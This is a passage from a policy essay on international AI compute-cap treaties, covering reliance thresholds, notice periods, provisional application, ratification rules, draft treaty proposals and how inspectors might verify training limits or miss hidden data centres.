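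Even with publicity, a competitor could not have judged the cost of holding back a model without knowing when it was ready, how much it would have earned and why the company held it back. Suppose a company holds back a model for two months and says this cost it $2 billion. Outsiders cannot tell whether that figure is right. If the model still needed a month of repairs, the company gave up only $1 billion, and if it also lacked the chips to serve customers during the second month, it gave up almost nothing.

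A company can prove that it released a model, but it would have a much harder time proving that it could have released one earlier. A reckless company could therefore pass off an ordinary delay as restraint.

Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, suggests some remedies for the wider problem. Neutral auditors could confirm a company's claims without publishing the evidence behind them, and governments could pay insiders who expose false ones. In a case like Claude's, an auditor could check when the model passed its final tests and which chips were available to run it. The lost revenue would remain an estimate, but competitors would know that the company had a finished model and chose to wait.

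## How far to rely on a signed AI commitment, and which treaty terms change the answer

A government can seldom be sure that a rival will keep a signed commitment, so it has to decide how likely compliance must be before restraint is worth the risk. That threshold depends on how much the government would lose if the rival cheated, and some treaty terms can reduce that loss before anyone ratifies.

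### The reliance threshold

Let R be what a government gains if both sides hold back instead of racing openly, and L what it loses if it holds back while the rival secretly does not. If p is the chance that the rival complies, restraint beats open racing when

p × R > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L ÷ (R + L)

With R = 1 and L = 3, this gives the 75% threshold used earlier for China. Monitoring lowers L if it exposes a secret training run early enough for the government to restart its own. If early detection cut L to 0.5, the threshold would fall to 33%.

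Real monitoring would catch only some cheating. Suppose L is 0.5 when the government finds out early and 3 when it doesn't. With a 60% chance of finding out early, the average loss is 1.5 and the threshold is 60%. Raising that chance to 90% lowers the threshold to 43%.

The rule compares restraint with open racing, but a government can also cheat by secretly training above the cap. Suppose it would gain 2 by cheating while its rival complied, and nothing if the rival found out and resumed racing. It would then gain more on average by cheating than the 1 it gets from mutual restraint if the chance of detection was below 50%. Both governments could therefore pass the reliance test and still be tempted to cheat.

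The rule also treats p as fixed, although Patell and Guest warn that a state's intentions may change as it gets close to dominance. L depends on what a government fears. A government that thinks very large models would endanger everyone loses less by staying out of a race, because joining would add to the danger.

### What a notice period is worth

Notice periods matter more when technology changes quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that the model completes half the time. Over a notice period it would grow by

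2^(months ÷ 3.6)

Three months' notice spans a 1.8-fold rise, six months a 3.2-fold rise and twelve months a tenfold rise.

If the United States started training above the compute cap without warning and China needed six months to catch up, American models might by then handle tasks about three times as long as Chinese models could. If the United States instead gave six months' notice and kept to the cap until the notice period ended, both countries could prepare and start on the same day. Slow detection has a similar effect to a lack of notice, since each month of undetected cheating could give the cheating country a lead of about 21% in task length.

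These figures measure capability only roughly. A model that handles tasks three times as long is not three times as useful to an army. METR's tasks are also largely about software, and models do worse where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics.

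The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A change of that size would put the six-month rise between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. The horizons of individual models were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend comes from developers racing without a cap, so progress under a treaty would probably be slower.

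### Obligations that start at signature

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force. Rydberg cites the International Law Commission's 2021 guidelines, under which this provisional application is legally binding and a state is responsible for any breach. Provisional application therefore requires much more than the interim obligation. If the United States applied the compute cap provisionally, a government laboratory that trained a model even slightly above the cap would clearly put the country in breach.

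States have used provisional application in arms control, for example for the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. In 2009 arbitrators held that provisional application had bound Russia to the Energy Charter Treaty, which it signed in 1994 but never ratified.

A state can normally end provisional application at once, but negotiators can prevent this by writing in a notice period. The compute cap, for example, could require six months' notice before ratification as well as after it. Resistance from legislatures is harder to overcome. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an agreement on sharing bank data with the United States, less than two weeks after its provisional application began. American senators who objected to the 2016 statement on nuclear testing would probably object more strongly to a president who applied a whole treaty without them. The president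 would still need a statute to restrain private companies.

Monitoring can start at signature too, as it did under the nuclear test ban. For the compute cap, the two governments could exchange lists of their largest data centres and allow a few visits while their legislatures deliberated. This would lower L when the legal obligations were weakest.

A government cannot take back what inspectors have learned if the other side then refuses to ratify. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in an arms control "dead zone". Its military and civilian uses are so similar and so closely connected that thorough monitoring would expose both military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies should instead agree on ways to tell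 military systems from civilian ones, such as watermarks or distinct hardware. That might calm some fears about weapons, but it would not limit the size of training runs.

### Who has to ratify, and when

The United States and China could ratify a treaty together, with the US Senate and the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress voting in the same month and the governments exchanging ratification documents soon afterwards. Neither government would then have to defend the treaty at home for years while the other did nothing. However, the treaty would have to wait for the slower legislature, and each side could blame the other for delay. Russia, for example, tied its ratification of START II to American votes that never took place.

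A treaty among many states needs a rule on how many must ratify before it takes effect. If twenty countries signed the compute cap and each had an independent 80% chance of ratifying, there would be about a 1% chance that all twenty ratified and about an 80% chance that at least fifteen did. Requiring any fifteen to ratify would therefore avoid the kind of deadlock that has held up the test ban treaty, where any one of 44 states can block entry into force.

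The drawback is that the cap could take effect when only one of the United States and China had ratified. That country would then be bound while its main rival was free to race, and for fear of this, either might refuse to ratify. Negotiators could avoid the problem by letting the monitoring body start work after any fifteen ratifications but delaying the cap until both the United States and China had ratified.

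### Small steps in turn

Rivals can also limit themselves a little at a time, each taking a step only after the other has taken one. The United States might admit inspectors to one data centre, China might then do the same, and both might later stop their military laboratories from exceeding the cap.

Smaller steps do not lower the threshold by themselves. If a step is a tenth the size of the full commitment, R and L both shrink to a tenth and the threshold is still 75%. But each side risks less while it learns about the other. Suppose China initially puts the chance that the United States is sincere at 50%, and that 95% of sincere governments but only half of insincere ones would complete each step. One completed step would raise China's estimate to 66%, and two would raise it to 78%.

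An insincere government might complete every low-stakes step and cheat only when the stakes were high, in which case the early steps would reveal very little. Four six-month steps would also take two years, and at METR's rate, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that period.

### What the draft AI treaties provide

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want governments to prevent the creation of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a ten-thousandth of the compute cap used here. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips for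 AI data centres) would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring.

The draft is much weaker on the period before it takes effect. Its closing articles cover amendment, duration and withdrawal, but not how many states must ratify or what signatories must do in the meantime. Countries would then have 120 days from entry into force to submit their first register of chips, and at METR's rate, AI time horizons would roughly double in that time.

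Scher and colleagues would let models trained before entry into force stay in use, with further training limited to 10^23 operations per run. They accept this partly because developers have already published the weights of many such models, which nobody can now recall. But the exemption gives every signatory a reason to finish its largest training runs before the treaty binds it. Applying the training ban provisionally would remove that incentive, at least for governments willing to do so.

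Even after the treaty enters into force, either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A government must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council approves the inspection by consensus, and those two countries would be the council's first two members. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the data its technical body collects and by protecting their own intelligence gathering.

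Scher and colleagues also describe a step-by-step route to the agreement, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. It begins with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second stage adds secure communication channels, yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would negotiate the ban only in the third stage, while testing ways to verify it. The incident channel of September 2026 fits the second stage, but neither government has announced disclosures or advance notice of that kind.

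*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that would allow training runs above a compute threshold but have public AI safety institutes examine each model during development. Governments would have to pause any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Governments that would reject a cap might accept this, because they would give up nothing unless an examiner found a problem.

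A rival would find it harder to rely on a commitment based on "unacceptable risk" than on one based on a count of operations, because risk is a matter of judgement and the count is the same in Washington and Beijing. Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may get the deepest access only to models built in their own country, and would then have to accept each other's findings. China might depend on an American institute's honesty about an American model. They suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. Their recommended provisions do not cover entry into force, interim application or notice of withdrawal.

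*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems above an agreed amount of computation and protecting whistleblowers, but it would leave the creation of an enforcement agency to further negotiations. States could therefore be bound by a cap before agreeing on who would enforce it.

### What inspectors could check, and what they could miss

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors verifying a training limit must confirm both that declared computing is what its owner says it is and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing.

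For the first task, inspectors can monitor the connection between a data centre and the outside world, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes, or check whether the centre's power use matches the declared work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to check where chips are by timing their replies to trusted servers. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 500 kilometres away, but this method can't locate a chip that doesn't reply.

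Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI with confidence, but a determined state could probably still get around the technical methods. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work need much less preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work against a small and loyal team. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic about the near term, concluding that governments could probably verify many agreements very soon, given strong political will and some cooperation from the countries they monitor.

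Hidden data centres are harder to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), outsiders can mostly detect unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 that a state has concealed. States might also hide data centres underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not seriously investigated how detectable these are.

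How much a hidden site matters depends on the cap. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision often used for training. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach various caps if its chips ran at half that speed.

| Cap on a training run | Hidden site with 10,000 H100s | Hidden site with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations (MIRI's draft) | 2.3 days | 6 hours |
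| 10^26 operations | 8 months | 23 days |
| 10^28 operations (the compute cap) | 64 years | 6.4 years |

A single hidden site could therefore exceed MIRI's limit before anyone noticed, but would struggle to exceed the compute cap. Several sites working together would be faster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that developers could split a run among many providers to stay below reporting thresholds, and that within a decade distributed training could make the largest runs physically hard to detect.

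A high cap is easier to verify, but it loses its effect sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could match today's 10^28-operation model with about 1.1 × 10^27 operations, without breaking the cap, so inspectors couldn't tell from the operation count alone what a finished model can do. If the two governments lowered the cap to that level, a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could exceed it after about eight and a half months.

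### China's decision

Suppose the United States and China have both signed the compute cap, and China is deciding whether to keep its developers under it. The table uses R = 1 and L = 3, but L falls to 0.5 if China discovers cheating early.

| Situation | Chance that the United States complies | Threshold | Should China hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 50% | 75% | No |
| Signature, with a 60% chance of early detection | 50% | 60% | No |
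| The same, after the United States completes one reciprocal step | 66% | 60% | Yes |
| Ratification without monitoring | 80% | 75% | Yes |
| The same, with a 25% chance that American intentions change | 60% | 75% | No |
| The same, with a 90% chance of early detection | 60% | 43% | Yes |

The probabilities are invented, but they show that monitoring can support restraint when ratification alone does not. Monitoring also protects China if a later president turns against the treaty, because China does not need to know in advance who that president will be.

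The 50% figure for a signature is probably too high, since nothing yet requires American companies to comply. China would care about those companies' training runs as much as the government's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

Early detection helps China only if it can respond. Washington restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so China might need a year or more to assemble enough for a competing run. If early warning reduced China's loss only to 2, its threshold would still be 68% even with a 90% chance of early warning. The United States, which has more chips, could accept the same treaty at a much lower chance of compliance. China might therefore reasonably ask for terms that Washington does not need, such as a longer notice period or permission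 to stockpile chips under inspection.

### A developer's decision

An American developer might also have to decide whether to stay under the signed cap before Congress passes a law to enforce it. It would have to rely on every serious competitor to do the same. If it had three American rivals and one Chinese rival, each with an independent 90% chance of staying under the cap, there would be about a 66% chance that all four did.

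A company's threshold would probably also be higher than a government's. The company would bear the whole loss if customers and investors went elsewhere, but everyone would share the benefit of safer AI. If R were 0.5 and L were 3, it would need to be 86% sure that its competitors would comply. It would also have fewer ways to detect violations, since it has no satellites or right of inspection and might first learn of a large training run when a competitor released the model.

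A law with real penalties would discourage the developer from breaking the cap and make its American rivals more likely to comply. If each of the three American rivals became 99% likely to comply and the Chinese company 80%, there would be a 78% chance that all four would comply. That is still below 86%, so the developer might obey the law but lobby to weaken it unless China's compliance became more certain.

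The signature is more useful to the developer for planning. A large data centre takes years to build and pay for, and the cap might be in force by the time it opens. The developer could choose a design that would also be profitable for running finished models, rather than one that only made sense for training above 10^28 operations. It would then lose less if the treaty took effect, and would still have the chips if it never did.
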